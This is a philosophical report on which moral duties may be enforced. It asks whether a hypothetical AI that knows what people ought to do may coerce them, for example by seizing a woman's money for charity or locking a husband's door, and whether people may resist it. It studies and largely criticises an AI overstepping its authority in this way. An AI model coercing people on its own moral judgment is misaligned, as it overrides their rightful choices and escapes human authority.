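# Which moral duties may be enforced, and whether an AI may force people to do what they ought

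## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Moral philosophers have long distinguished duties that other people may enforce from duties that they may not. The police may pull a man off the neighbour he is beating, and a court may take part of a defaulter's wages to pay his creditor. A woman whose friend nursed her through an illness has a duty to be grateful, but few people think that anyone may force her to say thank you. Cruft (2026), in *What are Duties?*, counts duties not to kill or assault, contractual duties and duties of emergency rescue as enforceable. He counts duties of gratitude, duties of romantic fidelity and the duty not to fuss and grumble as unenforceable.

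An enforceable duty is a moral duty that someone may make its bearer perform, by force or threat, without wronging the bearer. A person who neglects an unenforceable duty also acts wrongly, but no one may use force or threats to make them perform it. Both kinds of duty differ from a mere reason to act. A householder has some reason to repaint a grey wall that spoils the street (Cruft's example) but does no wrong by leaving it grey.

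So far, only people and their institutions have enforced moral duties, and they are often mistaken about what others ought to do. An AI might be mistaken less often, and might also have the power to make people do what they ought. Would it be wrong for the AI to use that power? If so, could people rightly resist it?

An obvious objection to any moral enforcer is that it may be wrong about morality, but that objection would weaken as the AI improved. To see whether any other objection remains, this report assumes that whenever the AI judges that someone ought to do something, that person does have the duty. It does not assume that the AI is right about what it may do in response, because that is the point in dispute. An AI that was right about that too would not enforce any duties that it is wrong to enforce, if such duties exist, so the conflict would never arise.

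### Two arguments

The case for a right to resist runs as follows.

1. Some moral duties are unenforceable.
2. Whoever forces a person to perform an unenforceable duty wrongs that person.
3. An AI that made people do everything they ought to do would force them to perform unenforceable duties along with the rest, and so would wrong them.
4. A person whom someone is wronging may resist, provided the resistance is necessary and proportionate.
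5. So humans may sometimes resist an AI that is right about morality.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that this conclusion is strange, because the people it protects would be fighting for the chance to keep doing something wrong.

1. No one has a right to neglect a duty.
2. Making a person do something wrongs that person only if he or she had a right not to do it.
3. So making people perform their duties does not wrong them.
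4. So people whom an AI forces to do their duty, and nothing more, have no wrong to resist.

John Stuart Mill held something close to this. In a passage of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that Cruft quotes, Mill wrote that duty may be "exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt". He allowed that prudence, or the interests of others, might count against exacting it, but the person who had the duty would have no ground for complaint if it were exacted.

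Both arguments lean on the words "right" and "wrong", and each of those words covers more than one thing.

### Claims, liberties and liability

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld thought that lawyers used "right" for several different relations and drew bad conclusions from the mixture. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated them, and moral philosophers have since taken over his scheme. Two of his relations matter most here. With slight changes of wording, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry defines them like this:

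- A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
- A has a *liberty* (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it.

A claim and its matching duty are the same fact described from each party's side. If a landowner has a claim that a stranger stay off her land, the stranger has a duty to her to stay off. A liberty means only that the person who has it does no wrong by using it. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise to let him. He has a liberty to eat the salad, so he violates no right of theirs if he eats it. But he has no claim against their interference, so they violate no right of his if they hold on to the dish.

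The opposing argument's premise that "no one has a right to neglect a duty" is true by definition if "right" means liberty. But forcing someone wrongs that person if it violates a *claim* against being forced, so the argument needs to show that people who lack the liberty to neglect a duty also lack this claim. Hohfeld's definitions do not show this. He criticised an English judge, Lord Lindley, for a similar error in the other direction. Lindley had inferred from a man's liberty to trade with whom he liked that everyone else had a general duty not to hinder him. A "right to do wrong", as philosophers use the phrase, is a claim against interference with an act that one has no liberty to do. Hohfeld's scheme allows for such claims but does not show that any exist.

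Hohfeld also made liberties relative to particular people. Suppose the man owns the salad and contracts with one acquaintance never to eat it. He now has no liberty to eat it with respect to her, but keeps his liberty with respect to everyone else. This matters for an AI, which will often be a third party to the duties it enforces. A husband may have no answer to his wife when she reproaches him for infidelity, but that doesn't settle whether he has an answer to an AI.

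Hohfeld and the philosophers of self-defence use the word *liability* in different senses. For Hohfeld, it is the correlative of a power, which is the ability to change someone's duties and claims. A captain can order a midshipman to scrub the deck, so the midshipman has a liability, though he has done nothing to deserve one. In the debate about force, liability means that a person has lost a claim against some particular use of it, usually through his own conduct. *The Implications of Failing to Assist* (Barry and Øverland 2014) takes this second sense, the relevant one for enforcement, from Jeff McMahan: a person is liable to a burden if imposing it would neither wrong her nor violate her rights. Hohfeld's remarks on assault show how someone can lose a claim in this way. When one man puts another in fear of bodily harm, the victim no longer has a duty to keep his hands off the attacker,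 to the extent needed to repel the attack.

### Acting wrongly and wronging someone

Acting wrongly also differs from wronging someone. To wrong someone is to violate a claim that person holds, which gives them a complaint that bystanders lack. Thompson points out in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* that one can act wrongly without wronging anyone. Suppose someone lies in reply to an unjustly intrusive question. Thompson suggests that the liar may have reason to be ashamed but does not seem to have wronged the questioner. Murder and promise-breaking are different because each has a victim.

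The second step of the argument for resistance depends on this difference. There might be excellent reasons never to force people to be grateful that have nothing to do with any claim of the ungrateful. For example, a state that policed gratitude would need informers in every family, and everyone would be worse off. If that were the only objection, an AI that enforced gratitude would act wrongly, but the person it forced to say thank you would have no special complaint. The argument therefore has to show that the force wrongs the person forced, not only that enforcing the duty would be wrong.

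On Cruft's classification, a duty can be owed to somebody and still be unenforceable. He gives gratitude and romantic fidelity as examples. People owe these to particular persons, who have a complaint if they do not get them, but he holds that neither duty may be enforced.

Philosophers also divide duties into perfect and imperfect. A perfect duty fixes what its bearer must do, such as repay a particular lender a set sum on a set date. An imperfect duty leaves its bearer some choice, called *latitude*, about when, how and for whom to act. The standard example is beneficence, or doing good to others, especially those in need. Cruft gives beneficence as a typical example of a duty that people arguably owe to no one in particular, but reports Matthew Kramer's contrary view that the possible beneficiaries hold the right disjunctively, meaning that one or another of them holds it. Latitude comes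 in degrees, and even a rescuer may have a little. Barry and Øverland think that a bystander who can save a drowning child does his duty if he saves her at any point while he still can, so long as the delay leaves her no worse off. Kant's division between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they cannot, overlaps with the division between perfect and imperfect duties but is distinct from it.

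### Coercion, blocking and compelling

Coercion is getting someone to act, or not to act, by physical force or threat. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes two kinds. Physical coercion works directly on the body, as when someone locks a prisoner in. Volitional coercion arranges a person's situation so that he must act to avoid some harm. A robber who says "your money or your life" uses volitional coercion, because the victim hands over the wallet himself.

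On some accounts, a threat is coercive only if it is illegitimate, so a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is not coercing anyone. If we used the word this way, saying that an AI coerces people would already imply that it wrongs them, which is the question at issue. This report therefore uses "coercion" as a neutral term that covers threats made by both the officer and a robber.

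Persuasion is not coercion, because an AI that argues with people, reminds them of their duties or tells them uncomfortable facts leaves the decision with them. Rewards are generally not coercive either. A threat proposes to make a person worse off for refusing, and an offer proposes to make a person better off for agreeing, so telling them apart requires a baseline for "worse" and "better". Kiener explains the difficulty with an example from Robert Nozick. An owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick treats it as a threat because the slave would prefer the course of events that morality requires. Similarly, an AI that runs a town's electricity and "rewards" charitable households by not cutting them off is threatening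 them. Some philosophers hold that even genuine offers can coerce people who have no acceptable alternative, but ordinary rewards do not raise this worry.

Coercion can also *block* a person from doing something forbidden or *compel* them to do something required. Blocking usually leaves more freedom. A man prevented from hitting his neighbour can still go for a walk, while a man compelled to carry out a rescue must keep at it until it is finished. Compelling usually requires a threat, because force alone can hold a man back but can seldom make him swim to someone's rescue.

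A duty may be enforceable, but not by everyone. Andrew Gold's *A Moral Rights Theory of Private Law* uses the term "moral enforcement rights" for cases where one individual may legitimately use coercion to make another comply with a moral duty. A creditor, for example, may take a debtor to court. A stranger who takes the money from the debtor on the creditor's behalf has a weaker case, even if the amount is correct, because the stranger lacks *standing*, the moral position that entitles one agent rather than another to enforce a given duty. An AI might also judge correctly what people owe and still lack standing to make them pay.

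### Four cases

In *Assault*, a man is about to hit his neighbour and an AI restrains him. The restraint seems easy to justify because the man's duty is perfect, the neighbour has a claim against being hit, and the restraint is brief and only blocks the blow. Any human bystander could justifiably do the same, so anyone whose objection to AI enforcement also rules out restraint in this case would have to explain what the bystander has that the AI lacks.

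In *Pond*, a child is drowning and the AI cannot reach her. A passer-by could pull her out and would only get his clothes wet, but he walks on, and the AI threatens him until he turns back. The AI is compelling someone who did nothing to put her in the water, which makes the case harder than it looks when we only compare her life with his wet clothes. Barry and Øverland observe that if he had pushed her in, it would be fairly uncontroversial that others could make him sacrifice a lot to get her out. They think an innocent bystander clearly has a duty to help, but that it is controversial what others may compel him to do.

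In *Giving*, a well-off woman has a duty to give money to people in need but is not going to. The AI takes the money from her account and sends it to them. States do something similar when they tax wages, and Barry and Øverland mention taxation as an ordinary way of compelling people to discharge their duties to assist. But her duty has latitude. She might have chosen another cause or another month, and perhaps no particular recipient could have demanded the money from her. It is also unclear whether the AI has made her do her duty, because the money reached people in need without any act of hers. *Giving* counts as compelling only in the loose sense that the AI secures, at her expense, the result she had a duty to bring about.

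In *Affair*, a husband has promised to be faithful and is on his way out to meet someone else. The AI locks the front door. Many people will find this the most objectionable of the four cases, but it is hard to say why. Like the restraint in *Assault*, the lock only stops him from doing something, does not injure him and need not last long. His duty leaves him no latitude about tonight, and he owes it to his wife. The harm he is about to do her may well be worse than a punch. Someone who thinks the AI may hold the man's arm in *Assault* but may not lock the husband's door therefore cannot explain the difference by latitude, the lack of a victim, or the greater burden of being compelled to act.

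## Natural law and Adam Smith: help cannot be extorted among equals

The natural lawyers of the seventeenth century, who tried to work out by reason what people and states owe one another, sorted duties by whether anyone had a right to exact them. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius described a person's right as a moral quality that entitles him to have or do something. He called a perfect right a *faculty* and an imperfect right an *aptitude*. Faculties include a man's liberty, his property and a creditor's power to demand payment. An aptitude is closer to merit. It makes someone a fitting recipient of a benefit, but he cannot demand it.

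### Grotius and Pufendorf on perfect and imperfect rights

Grotius asked when a state may go to war. Independent states have no court above them, so war takes the place of a lawsuit, and he held that neither war nor a lawsuit may be used to collect what people owe only out of charity or gratitude. In a later chapter, *On the Unjust Causes of War*, he argues that a moral duty justifies force only if the other party has a right to exact it. *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations* (Salam 2014) quotes a fuller translation, which gives the example of Rome's war on the king of Cyprus on a charge of ingratitude. Grotius thought that such a charge could not justify a war, since a kindness whose return could be demanded would be a contract.

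That is a good reason not to enforce gratitude, but it does not apply to charity. A starving stranger who asks for bread has given nothing earlier, so forcing someone to feed him would not turn a gift into a contract. For charity, Grotius says only that nobody has a right to exact it, which nearly repeats the claim that charity is unenforceable. He also thought that human laws could create a right to exact what had been only a virtue, and that a state may compel its citizens to put their grain into a common store during a famine. Salam finds that Grotius never made clear whether the law *must* leave imperfect duties unenforced or only *may*.

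Samuel Pufendorf, the German jurist who adopted the distinction later in the century, linked it to force more bluntly. In passages that Salam quotes, he says that the holder of a perfect right may sue or, where there is no court, use violence, while the holder of an imperfect right may only complain of the other person's inhumanity. He even let people who make promises choose which kind of right to give. A powerful man who promises someone a recommendation may bind himself in earnest without giving that person a right to exact it, so that he earns more gratitude when he keeps his word. A defender of the husband in *Affair* could say that couples who vow fidelity also bind themselves without giving each other a right to exact it.

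Unlike Grotius, Pufendorf tried to explain why some duties may be enforced and others may not. He argued that courts could hardly weigh all the circumstances that make a favour larger or smaller, and that good people need room to act well without compulsion and to win praise for it. He also argued that people have less need to insist on duties that merely improve society than on those that keep it in existence.

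Salam finds these reasons insufficient. A person can act out of respect for a duty even when the law also requires it, and any loss of praise may be smaller than the law's benefit. A law requiring careful driving protects people whatever the drivers' motives, whereas a law requiring birthday wishes would achieve nothing, because their worth depends entirely on the intention behind them. Rescue is harder to judge. Salam cites an argument by Landes and Posner that praise motivates rescuers more than the threat of punishment would, so a legal duty might even reduce rescues. As for the contrast between preserving society and improving it, Pufendorf himself thought that states exist to secure the public welfare as well as to restrain evil, and such a state has no obvious reason to enforce only the duties without which society would collapse.

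Even if Pufendorf's reasons persuaded lawmakers to leave gratitude alone, they would not give the ungrateful man a claim against being forced.

### Smith's argument from resentment

Adam Smith came closer to providing such a claim. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he judges conduct by asking whether an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter, would share the feelings of the people involved. His argument about force has five steps.

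1. Resentment, the feeling that prompts people to repel or punish someone, exists for defence and for nothing else.
2. The impartial spectator therefore shares it only when someone does, or attempts, real and positive hurt to particular people.
3. Force and punishment are proper, among equals, only where the spectator shares the resentment behind them.
4. A person who merely fails to help does no positive hurt. He only withholds a good that others might reasonably have expected.
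5. So others may blame him, but they may not punish him or force him to help.

Smith's first example is a man who refuses to help a benefactor who now needs him. Smith condemned the man, and thought that gratitude came nearer to a perfect obligation than any other duty of beneficence. Yet he wrote that forcing the man to do what every impartial spectator would approve of would be "still more improper than his neglecting to perform it". Because the spectator's approval is Smith's standard of proper conduct, his objection to force does not depend on any doubt about what the man ought to do.

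Smith took the same view of a man who refuses to relieve the misery of others when he could do so "with the greatest ease". Everybody blames him, Smith says, but nobody imagines that the sufferers have a right to extort his help. They can complain, and onlookers can advise and persuade, but Smith says it would be the height of insolence for equals to use force.

Smith's next chapter suggests why forcing this man to help would wrong him as well as be insolent. Smith holds there that the only proper motive for hurting someone is just indignation at an evil that person has done. Someone who has merely failed to help has done no evil of this kind, so whoever hurts him to make him help commits an injury. Smith also allows people to defend themselves against injuries. If all these steps hold, a person may rightfully resist an equal who forces him to be charitable.

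Smith also made a point similar to Pufendorf's. Merchants who trade services without affection can sustain a society, though a less happy one, but people who are always ready to injure each other cannot. Even robbers must refrain from robbing one another to stay together. Smith called justice the pillar that holds up the building and beneficence an ornament. This explains why people care most about enforcing justice, but it does not show that they may enforce nothing else, since a duty can be worth enforcing even if society would survive without it.

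### Does the passer-by in *Pond* do any harm?

The passer-by in *Pond* is almost exactly like the man Smith describes, who could relieve misery with the greatest ease. On Smith's view, another passer-by may reproach him but not threaten him. Many people will find this hard to accept, and it conflicts with Cruft's classification.

Whether the passer-by harms the child depends on what we compare his conduct with. He leaves her no worse off than if he had never come along, since she would have drowned anyway, but much worse off than if he had done his duty. Smith cannot use the second comparison, because by that standard the ungrateful man also harms his benefactor, and every neglected duty to help becomes an injury. He therefore needs the first, by which a father living alone with his baby in a place with no government does not harm her if he stops feeding her, since she would have starved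 without him too. Yet neighbours who forced him to hand over some food would hardly be guilty of insolence. Smith could reply that the father made her dependent on help by bringing her into the world, but he would then have to explain why that makes failing to feed her a positive hurt.

Smith might instead appeal to what spectators feel. If the drowning child's mother, unable to swim, watched from the far bank as the passer-by glanced at his shoes and walked on, she would surely resent him, and most onlookers would share her resentment. Few of them would think her presumptuous if she threatened to throw a stone at him unless he went in, and many legal systems now punish people who refuse an easy rescue. By Smith's own test, these reactions count in favour of force. He could insist that the onlookers feel hatred rather than resentment, since he thought hatred a fitting response to bad conduct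 that hurts nobody. But he would need a reason to call it hatred other than his view that the passer-by has done no harm.

Step 3 is also doubtful. In *Pond*, the case for force rests on the child's need and how little the passer-by would have to give up to meet it. Someone could accept that case without thinking that the passer-by had harmed the child.

Grotius and Pufendorf gave need more weight than Smith did. Both held that a person in desperate need may take what he must have to survive from someone else's property without committing theft. Grotius reasoned, as Salam explains, that the people who first introduced private property must have intended this exception. Pufendorf added that the needy man must first seek the owner's consent, must not take from an owner in the same need, and must make restitution. Within those limits, he thought, extreme need lets a person claim what others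 owe him out of humanity as if he had a perfect right to it. This reasoning would let a rescuer take a passer-by's boat against his will. Forcing the passer-by to wade in himself goes further, because it takes his labour and not just his goods.

So we can defend Smith's fourth step against *Pond* only if we define harm narrowly, and the narrower the definition, the less obvious it is that only harm justifies force. This objection is weaker against his view of ingratitude, at least where nobody's life depends on the return of a favour.

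### What makes someone a superior

Smith confined his rule to equals. A superior, he wrote, may sometimes oblige those under his jurisdiction to treat one another well, and everyone will approve. His examples are laws that make parents maintain their children and children maintain their parents. Besides prohibiting injuries, the magistrate may discourage vice and command "mutual good offices to a certain degree". Smith argued that disobeying a sovereign becomes punishable even when he commands something previously indifferent, so it must be more punishable when he commands something that people already deserved great blame for omitting.

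Carrasco (2023), in *Smith at 300*, first found this passage an inexplicable contradiction, but came to think it fits the rest of Smith's theory. The rules of justice are precise and the same for everyone, so people can enforce them before any government exists. What beneficence requires depends on circumstances and varies between societies, so people can enforce it only once there is a government. This leaves open what the government contributes. If it contributes only knowledge of how much help people owe, an AI with that knowledge could take its place, but knowledge would not be enough if the government also contributes the authority to lay down a common rule.

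Smith's wording favours reading "superior" as someone with authority. He writes of "jurisdiction" and of a magistrate "entrusted" with power, and he describes equals as they stand before civil government exists. He also applies the rule for equals to a father and son, though the father may well be wiser, and to a benefactor and the man who has treated him badly. AdamSmithWorks' *When Can Superiors Act Superior?* (2022) also reads Smith's superior as someone with legal authority, such as a judge or a legislator, so an expert is not the superior of a non-expert. On this reading, an AI that is only morally wiser than the people around it counts as their equal. It may advise and persuade them, and it may use force to stop the blow in *Assault*, as any neighbour could, but it may not extort kindness.

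The eighteenth-century Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui gave wisdom a larger role. In *Of the foundation of sovereignty, or the right of commanding*, he agreed that neither irresistible strength nor an excellent nature gives anyone a right to command. He reasoned that if a being were merely more excellent than himself, he could still think his own intelligence sufficient to direct his conduct. But if it also had superior power, the wisdom to know what would make him happy and the goodness to pursue it, his own reason would compel him to approve of its rule. Burlamaqui thought this combination was the basis of the authority of God, princes and fathers.

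A wise, powerful and benevolent AI seems to meet Burlamaqui's conditions. But his argument depends on the ruler seeking the happiness of the person it commands. In *Giving*, the AI takes a woman's money to benefit strangers. She could accept everything Burlamaqui says and still ask how this serves *her* happiness. He would have to answer that she gains overall from living under such rules, which may not be true of someone who is well off.

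The earlier natural lawyers gave less support to rule by the wise, though Pufendorf was not entirely consistent. Grotius denied that a people's fitness for servitude gives anyone a right to impose it on them, or that the benefits of a universal empire would give anyone a right to rule it. In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, Pufendorf's headings on the source of the power to impose obligations include "Not from bare Strength" and "Nor from Excellency of Nature only". As *Pufendorf’s Solution to the Puzzle of Consent and Natural Law* (2020) explains, he held that people are naturally equal, so one person gains authority over another only through the other's consent or some act of the other's. But one of the grounds he listed for demanding obedience is that someone wishes another person well, can provide for him better than he can for himself, and claims control over him. An AI's defenders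 could cite this passage and add that Pufendorf's equality holds between human beings, which an AI is not. Against them, Pufendorf also says that superior gifts of mind and body give nobody more freedom to injure others. Although he was speaking of gifted humans, it is not clear why this should stop applying when the gifts are greater or belong to a machine.

If a government appointed an AI to enforce its laws, the AI would have jurisdiction, and Smith would let it compel some beneficence. But he thought that no part of a lawgiver's work called for more delicacy and reserve. He warned that neglecting to compel beneficence leads to gross disorders, and that pushing it too far "is destructive of all liberty, security, and justice". Carrasco thinks the danger arises partly because beneficence lacks precise rules, and partly because the taxpayers who fund public help may disagree about how much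 to give and to whom. An AI that always knew what people owed would not need precise rules, but the taxpayers might still disagree with it.

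## Kant: only duties of right may be coerced

Smith's rule about force depends on what an impartial spectator would resent, and many spectators would resent the passer-by in *Pond*. Immanuel Kant wanted a rule that did not depend on anyone's feelings. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he derived the authority to coerce from an idea of freedom, and concluded that people may enforce duties of right but not duties of virtue, such as beneficence and gratitude. He gives the derivation in the first half of the book, the *Doctrine of Right*, and discusses duties of virtue in the second half, the *Doctrine of Virtue*.

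### How Kant derives the authority to coerce

Guyer explains in *The Moral Foundation of Right* that "right" (*Recht* in German) is Kant's collective name for the obligations that people may enforce. In *The Science of Right* (an early English title for the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*), Kant begins by limiting right to people's outward conduct towards each other, and only as it affects the other's freedom of action. Whether an act satisfies or disappoints the other's wishes is irrelevant, so kindness and unkindness both fall outside right. People's aims are irrelevant too. When a trader buys goods to resell, whether the bargain was rightful depends on whether it left both parties free, not on whether he will make a profit.

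The derivation has seven steps.

1. Every human being has one innate right, which is freedom. Freedom means independence from the compulsory will of others, so far as this can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law.
2. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Kant calls this the Universal Principle of Right.
3. So anyone who hinders a person in such an action wrongs that person.
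4. An action that itself hinders freedom under a universal law is wrong.
5. Coercion also hinders freedom. But whatever resists an obstacle to an effect helps to bring the effect about, so coercion against a wrong is "a hindering of a hindrance of freedom" and agrees with freedom.
6. Every right therefore carries an authority to coerce whoever violates it.
7. In fact, having a right and having the authority to coerce are the same thing.

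Kant states the innate right to freedom a few pages after the other steps, but Guyer (2025), in *Morality, Right, and Responsibility*, treats it as the moral foundation of the whole doctrine. Freedom here has a narrower meaning than usual. A hermit with no food is free because no one else's will constrains him, but a well-fed slave is not, even if his master is indulgent.

"Right" in step 2 is also narrower than "morally right". Kant says that a person who doesn't care about my freedom, or who secretly wants to violate it, does me no wrong as long as he doesn't violate it. He even includes telling lies in innate freedom, unless the lie deprives someone of what is theirs, as when a swindler falsely claims that a contract was made. Otherwise the hearers can decide for themselves whether to believe it. Kant condemned lying severely in his ethics, so he clearly thought that a person could act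 within his rights and still act badly.

*Assault* fits step 5 exactly. The blow would hinder the neighbour's freedom, and the AI's grip on the man's arm hinders the blow. The same step suggests a limit on force, since an AI that broke the man's arm after he had given up would no longer be hindering a hindrance. Hirsch (2025) points out in *Sanctions and Coercion* that step 5 covers only physical force, which stops the wrongful act itself. Threats belong to Kant's account of lawmaking, in which the law announces a duty and gives people a motive to comply, such as fear of punishment.

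In step 7, permission to enforce an obligation is part of the right itself, not a separate addition to the obligation. Kant says that a creditor's right to payment means he can force the debtor to pay, not merely bring him to see that reason requires it, and that this force is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's.

Hirsch describes a promise, on Kant's principles, as an agreement that transfers one's choice to another person. A defaulting debtor therefore hinders the creditor, even though he seems to do nothing, because he withholds something over which the creditor already has a right. This is also why Kant's line between what may and may not be coerced does not follow the distinction between blocking and compelling. He lets people compel a promised payment, but not a gift.

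Kant's view of promises makes it harder to use his theory to defend the husband in *Affair*. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant says that keeping one's promise is "not properly a duty of virtue, but a duty of right". If a vow of fidelity is a promise of this sort, the wife has a right that others may enforce, contrary to Cruft's classification. Hirsch thinks that on Kant's principles even a promise to help a friend move house creates an enforceable obligation, and that people who want to avoid this should write a reservation into the agreement. To defend the husband as Pufendorf suggested, one would then have to argue that couples tacitly make such a reservation.

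### Why nobody can force a person to have an end

Kant gives two arguments against coercing virtue, which readers often run together. One is about ends and the other is about freedom.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the older English title for the introduction to the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant says that a duty of virtue is a duty to have a certain end. The two such ends are one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Beneficence requires a person to make other people's happiness her own end. Others can force her to do things that serve their ends, but Kant thinks it is a contradiction to suppose that they can force her to adopt an end, because adopting one is an act of her own freedom.

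In *Giving*, then, the AI has not made the woman do her duty. It has moved her money, but she cares no more about the strangers than she did before. *Giving* is therefore not a case of enforcement, but this does not show that the AI has wronged her. If the AI's aim was only to feed people, it has succeeded, even though she does not share that aim.

Kant concedes in the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* that laws cannot make anyone adopt a purpose, but may command outward actions conducive to it. In the *General Introduction*, he describes benevolence as a duty to perform external actions, yet he assigns it to ethics because only a law that people give themselves can require it. But if a legislator can command people to hand over money, the impossibility of forcing them to adopt a purpose does not explain why the legislator may not command them to give it to the poor.

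The argument also fails to separate the two classes of duty. A court can make a debtor pay, but it cannot make him pay out of respect for his creditor's rights, as he ethically should. Yet no one concludes that the court wrongs him by collecting the money. The argument does not apply to *Assault*, because the neighbour's claim is only that the man's fist should not land, and the AI can ensure that without changing the man's purposes.

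The argument counts most against an AI that tries to make people better. Kant denies that anyone can have a duty to promote another person's perfection, because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends by his own idea of duty. An AI that forced the woman to give so that she would become charitable would be attempting something only she can do. The attempt would therefore be futile, but Kant needs the other argument to show that it wrongs her.

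### Why forcing someone to help is itself a hindrance

The argument about freedom uses steps 2 and 3 of the derivation.

1. A person who withholds help leaves others free to pursue their own ends with whatever they have.
2. So withholding help can coexist with everyone's freedom, and is right in Kant's narrow sense, however bad it may be ethically.
3. Whoever hinders someone in an action that is right in this sense wrongs that person.
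4. Forcing people to help hinders them in using their goods and their labour for their own ends.
5. So forcing people to help wrongs them.

Notes on Kant's 1784 lectures, which Hirsch quotes, support the first premise. Kant told his students that if I contribute nothing to another person's happiness, I do not infringe his freedom but let him do what he wants.

In *Assault*, the man who tries to hit his neighbour cannot use this argument, because his blow could not coexist with the neighbour's freedom. The woman in *Giving* can use it because she has hindered nobody, so the AI has no hindrance to remove and becomes the first to hinder anyone when it takes her money. That gives her a complaint of her own, which neither Grotius nor Pufendorf could explain. She may also resist, at least against a private enforcer, because by stopping the transfer she would hinder a hindrance to her freedom. Kant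 would not have extended this to a tax collector, since he denied that subjects may ever actively resist the state. Her complaint holds even if the AI is right that she ought to give, because the argument does not depend on her being entitled to doubt it.

The argument from freedom also does not depend on latitude. Kant thought that beneficence has plenty of it, because the moral law prescribes only the maxim, the general policy of helping. This latitude allows people to limit one duty by another, as when love for one's parents limits what one does for one's neighbours, but not to make exceptions to the maxim. Kant gave helping a positive moral score and an ordinary failure to help a zero, and only refusal on principle a negative score. If the woman in *Giving* had resolved never to help anyone, Kant would have accused her of vice, and the latitude of beneficence would not excuse her. Even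 then, according to the argument from freedom, the AI may not take her money.

*Pond* is a harder case for the first premise. The passer-by hinders the child no more than the woman hinders the poor, so Kant must say that another private person wrongs the passer-by by threatening him until he wades in. Kant is still better placed here than Smith, who had to maintain that the passer-by does the child no harm. Kant can accept that the passer-by harms her greatly by any ordinary measure, because Kant asks only whether he subjects her to his will. The passer-by does not, since she is held by the water, which has no will.

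But the child is about to lose all her future freedom, and Kant, who founds his doctrine on freedom, needs a reason not to count this loss. His reason is that right governs the relation between one person's choices and another's, and does not aim to produce as much freedom as possible. A critic can accept that and still ask why no universal law could require easy rescues. Such a law would bind everyone alike, so it would respect the innate equality that Kant includes in freedom, which means that others may bind a person only to what he may bind them to in return. To exclude the law, Kant must add that only the protection of independence can justify limiting independence. This looks like a separate moral claim, and someone who thinks saving a life justifies a little compulsion has no obvious reason to accept it.

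Kant also rejects the exception that Grotius and Pufendorf made for desperate need. His example is a shipwrecked man who pushes another man off a plank to save himself. Kant exempts him from punishment because the threat of execution, which is uncertain, could not deter someone who would otherwise certainly drown. But Kant still says that the man acts wrongly, because no necessity "could make what is wrong lawful". One might forbid killing an innocent man but allow borrowing a boat, which is much less serious, but Kant states his principle without any such exception.

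### Duties of right that may be unenforceable

Onora O'Neill (2016) doubts that Kant's two classes of duty are as separate as he suggests. *From Principles to Practice*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection that contains her essay, sets out two objections. First, the classes overlap, because many duties of right are also duties of virtue by Kant's own account. Second, nobody can enforce at least two duties of right, the duty of equity and the duty to set up a system of justice, so we cannot divide all duties into enforceable duties of right and unenforceable duties of virtue. O'Neill concludes that we have reason to be cautious about this part of Kant's system.

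Kant holds that an act can be virtuous without being a *duty of virtue*, a term he reserves for duties to have an end. A merchant shows virtue when he keeps a contract that no one is able to make him keep, but his duty to keep it is a duty of right. Virtue supplies his motive, and if that motive fails, others are still entitled to compel him to keep the contract.

Equity is a harder case. In one of Kant's examples, the members of a trading company have agreed to share profits equally, but one partner has done more than the others and has lost more as a result. In another, a servant receives the wages agreed a year earlier in coin that has since lost much of its value. Kant insists that both are appealing to a right, not asking for a kindness. Yet he says that a court must turn them away, because the contract has no term covering this and the judge has no definite data from which to work out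 how much more they should get. He calls equity a "dumb goddess" whom only the court of conscience can hear.

Kant's two reasons for this have different implications for an AI. If the duty were unenforceable only because judges lack data, an AI that knew exactly what the partner deserved could make the company pay him, and the duty would become enforceable. But if it is unenforceable because the partners never agreed on anything beyond equal shares, even a perfect judge would have no further term to discover. Guyer concludes that equity lies outside right altogether because it can't be enforced. That would remove O'Neill's counterexample, but only by making enforceability part of the definition of right.

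Kant derives the duty to set up a system of justice from an old formula of Roman law, "give each his own". He says this is absurd if taken literally, because nobody can give people what they already have, so he reads it as a command to enter a state in which everyone's possessions are secure. Before there is a state, no court exists to enforce this duty, which is presumably why O'Neill counts it as unenforceable. Guyer, however, reads Kant as giving anyone the moral right to compel others to enter a state with them. The two readings may be compatible, because a duty that no institution exists to enforce can still be enforceable by individuals. Guyer's reading would also give an AI among stateless people some ground for forcing them to live under a common law, but not for replacing that law with its private judgment.

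O'Neill's examples are a bigger problem for Kant's system than for the argument for resistance, because they are duties of right that may turn out to be unenforceable. A critic of the woman's complaint in *Giving* would need a duty of virtue that someone may enforce, and Kant himself seems to provide one when he discusses the poor.

### Taxing the rich to support the poor

Kant says that the government may compel people with the means to support those who cannot meet their most basic needs, and that it should raise the money through compulsory levies, not merely voluntary gifts. He rejects lotteries because they increase the number of the poor, and he compares begging to robbery. He prefers that each generation support its own poor through a regular assessment, since large charitable endowments may let the idle make a living from poverty. He also lets the state make people pay for the care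 of abandoned children. He asks whether unmarried people with money should pay for this, but admits that nobody has found a solution that does not offend somewhat against right or morality.

Kant bases the state's right to tax property owners on what they owe in return for what it provides, although the tax looks like compulsory beneficence. He says the people have united by their common will into a society that has to maintain itself permanently, and have submitted to the power of the state so that it can preserve members who are unable to support themselves. Property owners owe their existence to this arrangement, because they depend on the state for protection and for what they need to live.

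So the tax collector is collecting what a rich woman owes as a citizen, not making her adopt the happiness of others as her end. After she pays, she still has her duty of beneficence. Kant limits the relief to basic needs, which also fits his view of what states are for. As Guyer notes, Kant rejected as paternalism the idea that a state should aim at its members' happiness.

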